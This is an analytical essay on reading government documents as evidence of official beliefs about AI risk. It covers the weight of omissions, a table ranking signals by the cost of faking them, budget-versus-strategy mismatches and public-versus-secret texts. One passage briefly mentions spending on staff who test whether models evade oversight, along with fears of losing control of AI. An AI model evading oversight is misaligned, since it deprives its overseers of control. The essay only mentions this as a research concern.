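How much an omission lowers the estimate depends on the document. If a worried government would leave the risk out of a study of AI's dangers only 10 percent of the time, its absence from that study would cut the estimated chance that the government is worried to just under 10 percent. An omission from a security strategy that covers the whole world in 29 pages is weaker evidence, because a worried government might leave the risk out for lack of space.

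Five strategies that omit the subject would lower the estimate to 18 percent if each were independent evidence. But if one administration wrote all five, a single instruction from the president could explain every omission, and the five together might be no better evidence than one.

A mention also has to be explicit to be strong evidence that an agency is worried. In 2026 the American intelligence agencies called for humans to keep control of machines, but an unworried agency might easily write the same thing. If an unworried agency would write it 20 percent of the time and a worried one 30 percent, the statement would raise the estimated chance that the agency is worried only from 50 to 60 percent.

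### Ranking evidence by the cost of faking it

Some official acts are better evidence of what a government believes because they are harder to fake. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm for backing down. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it implies. The table lists evidence from the easiest to fake to the hardest.

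| Evidence | Cost of faking it | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Very little | Pete Hegseth's slogan "Speed wins; speed dominates" |
| Public strategy | Criticism if policy differs | The White House's 2025 goal of leading the world in AI |
| Sworn testimony | Possible prosecution for lying | Tulsi Gabbard's warning to senators about autonomous machines |
| Binding directive | Staff time spent obeying it | Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days of release |
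| Budget | Money that could have gone elsewhere | The Pentagon's 2027 request for AI |
| Testing programme | Scarce experts and possibly awkward results | The AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos |
| Emergency plan | Training, equipment and agreed powers | The exercise required by America's 2022 catastrophic risk act |

Two of the examples fit their rows imperfectly. Knowingly lying to a congressional committee can be a crime even without an oath, so Gabbard's testimony carries some of the risk of sworn testimony whether or not she was under oath. The exercise is weak evidence of what the departments themselves believe, because Congress imposed it and the 2022 act does not name AI. An unrehearsed plan would be easy to fake and would belong much higher in the table.

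A speech can lead to stronger evidence. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that when Hegseth used his slogan, he also gave the Pentagon's AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast it deploys AI. The office then had to report at least monthly, so anyone who doubted the slogan could check whether the reports arrived.

There is some historical evidence for this ranking. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, analysed more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63. Soviet actions influenced the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than Soviet statements did, and private statements had more influence than public ones. The study measures what persuaded American officials, who could have been wrong but had strong reasons to judge carefully.

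Heavy spending suggests that a government is sincere, but it may not reveal whether the government holds a particular belief. A government that spends billions on military AI almost certainly thinks AI is useful in war. It might also fear losing control of AI, or it might never have considered the possibility. Evidence of that fear would have to come from spending to address the danger, such as salaries for people who test whether models evade oversight.

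### Counting words and cutting quotations

Defense One lists AI among the Pentagon's declining subjects because the 2026 strategy mentions it once, compared with four times in 2022 and twice in 2018. But the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

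The mismatch is just as large for space. By Defense One's count, references to space fell from 41 in 2022 to two in 2026. Yet the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes more than $75 billion for space, which the department calls its largest ever investment in space capabilities.

These are requests, and Congress may not grant them. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy as mandatory funding, which Congress would have to provide outside its ordinary annual spending bills. Even so, the size of the request strongly suggests that the department is still interested in AI and space.

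Even a simple count of mentions depends on the counting rules. Defense One found 52 mentions of Donald Trump where CSIS found 47. Defense One also acknowledges that raw numbers do not directly show what will happen to budgets.

Accurate quotations can also mislead. A campaigner could quote the British science office's 2023 paper as finding "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, and a sceptic could quote the words "highly unlikely" from the same paper. Either phrase alone would misrepresent the paper's judgment.

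### A headline that changed the author

In March 2024 the Miami radio station WIOD ran a story on the Gladstone report under a headline that began "State Dept: AI Poses 'Extinction-Level' Threat". WIOD's *State Dept* (2024) correctly says in its first sentence that the department commissioned the report, but later says the department compiled it. Readers of the headline would have thought the State Department had reached this conclusion, but according to the report's disclaimer, the views were those of its three authors.

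The headline on Egan's CNN story avoided this mistake by attributing the same alarming phrase to a "State Dept.-commissioned report".

The commission reveals something about what officials believed, but much less than WIOD's headline implied. Officials in one bureau thought AI's dangers were worth studying, either because they were worried or because they wanted to find out whether to worry.

### Whether strategies predict policy

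In *Understanding National Security Strategies Through Time*, Chin, Skinner and Yoo (2023) examined 23 American strategies issued between 1977 and 2022. They found that managing competition between great powers was a constant theme of recent strategies under presidents of both parties. Presidents use the documents to push a reluctant bureaucracy. Chin and colleagues believe that "if any words matter, the words in this document do", but accept that presidents may ignore their own strategies.

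*The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (Cohen, 2018) studied about a dozen Pentagon reviews from the quarter century after the Cold War and found a strong bias towards the status quo. Many of the reviews failed to foresee major events only a few years away. Even when a review was right, leaders often didn't move much money until months or years into a crisis. Officials working under that system would be slow to add a new danger such as loss of control over AI, whatever they privately thought of it.

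Cohen also found that outside reviews tend to be more hawkish, partly because of who sits on them and partly because they rarely have to work within a budget. Both causes apply to the congressional commission that proposed a race to AGI, which is another reason not to treat its recommendation as the government's view.

Strategy reviews matter more after a shock, according to *Why Strategic Planning Matters to National Security* (Tama, 2016). In 2011, Congress cut planned defence spending by about $500 billion over ten years. Barack Obama then ordered a new strategy and chaired several of the meetings. The Pentagon gave up maintaining forces large enough for long occupations, and the government decided to cut the Army and Marine Corps by 82,000 people. Obama already wanted to move in that direction, but the review helped win defence officials' support. Reviews held on a fixed schedule have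 seldom produced changes that large. If the same holds for AI, incidents like those of summer 2026 will probably change policy more than the next scheduled strategy will.

Budgets follow strategies only loosely. In *Did Dollars Follow Strategy?*, Sharp tested whether the 2020 defence budget followed the 2018 strategy, which put China and Russia first. According to USNI News, he found that the $738 billion plan suggested the Pentagon would fund lesser priorities. The Department of the Air Force (2026) told Congress that its 2027 request focused especially on the new defence strategy, but it also cited shortfalls that a recent military operation, Epic Fury, had exposed. A department asking for money also has an incentive to say that it is following the strategy.

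*Fighting Words* (Gannon, 2025) provides the best evidence that strategies are more than rhetoric. Gannon used language models to analyse more than 400 strategies and defence papers from 92 countries, published between 1962 and 2024. He measured how prominently and how favourably each government wrote about other states, and the results helped predict international crises and diplomatic visits in the following year. These findings support taking passages about China seriously, but they are little help in interpreting passages on AI, because Gannon measured attitudes to countries, not to threats such as an AI system beyond anyone's control.

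### Secret texts beside public ones

Declassified documents let readers compare what officials told the public with what they told each other. In February 2018, two months after Trump's first security strategy, the White House approved a secret plan for Asia, the National Security Council's *U.S. Strategic Framework for the Indo-Pacific* (2021). Its drafters assumed that China "seeks to dominate cutting-edge technologies, including artificial intelligence", and would use them to support authoritarian rule. *Statement from National Security Advisor Robert C. O'Brien* (2021) describes the plan as guidance for carrying out the public strategy in the region. An analyst in The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Declassifies Secret Document on Indo-Pacific Defense Strategy* also saw the public strategy's influence on the plan.

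Officials therefore described China as a technological rival in private as well as in public. But this is a single case, and O'Brien chose to publish the plan eight days before Trump left office, partly to reassure allies. The drafters had marked it for release not until the end of 2042. They had also marked its sentence on AI as unclassified, so that sentence was never very secret.

The secret plan called for a strategy capable of defending Taiwan, whereas American governments have generally avoided publicly promising to defend it. Public and secret nuclear policy also differed. In the 1960s Defense Secretary Robert McNamara publicly described deterrence as the ability to destroy Soviet society even after a surprise attack. Secret guidance described by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, gave priority to destroying Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces and sought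 to avoid cities in some attacks.

The strongest case against trusting public texts is the intelligence on Iraq in 2002. The CIA released a public paper on Iraqi weapons a week before Congress was due to vote on war. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compared it with the secret estimate and found three main changes:

- Editors had removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, so that opinions read as facts.
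- The public paper left out dissents from the Energy Department, the Air Force and the State Department's intelligence bureau.
- It also left out the agencies' "low confidence" about when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons, and added references to attacks on the American homeland.

Not every change made the threat look worse, since the public paper omitted an estimate that Iraq probably held between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. But a Senate committee concluded that removing the agencies' caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, notes that a draft of the public paper dates from July 2002, before the agencies wrote the estimate it was supposed to summarise.

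In these cases, public texts were a better guide to which countries worried officials than to how certain the officials were or what they planned to do. The 2026 threat assessment's passage on AI contains no "probably" or "almost certainly", which may mean that the analysts were sure of their conclusions or that an editor removed their qualifiers.

### The sceptic and the literal reader

Public strategies reveal what a government wants people to think of it, even though they may be little more than public relations. ECFR's *Lies, damned lies, and National Security Strategies*, from a European think tank, describes American strategies as "political advertising and geopolitical signaling" and suspects that Trump never read his first one. Hall (2025), in *Trump’s 2025 National Security Strategy is a clear articulation*, argues that the 2025 text is useful because it shows how the government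 wants to be seen. Talmadge (2025), in *Breaking down Trump’s 2025 National Security Strategy*, finds no coherent strategy in it but thinks it exposes the administration's ideology. The secret plan of 2018 suggests that what governments write about China and AI is not all public relations, because it was not written to impress the public.

Taking the texts literally can also mislead a reader. Boot, in *Trump Security Strategy a Study in Contrasts*, found much of the 2017 strategy at odds with what the president believed. The 2025 strategy calls for an American lead in AI, yet Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent cut. One think tank cited by ThePrint warned that such exports could shrink America's advantage in AI computing power from tenfold to fivefold. Supporters of the sales also wanted American leadership, so a literal reader would have understood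 the goal but might have predicted the wrong policy.

Inferring a government's beliefs from what a document omits is even riskier. The White House's December 2025 strategy did not mention AI's dangers, but by the following August the same administration was regularly holding back frontier models. Officials may have changed their minds after the summer's incidents, or they may have been worried all along.
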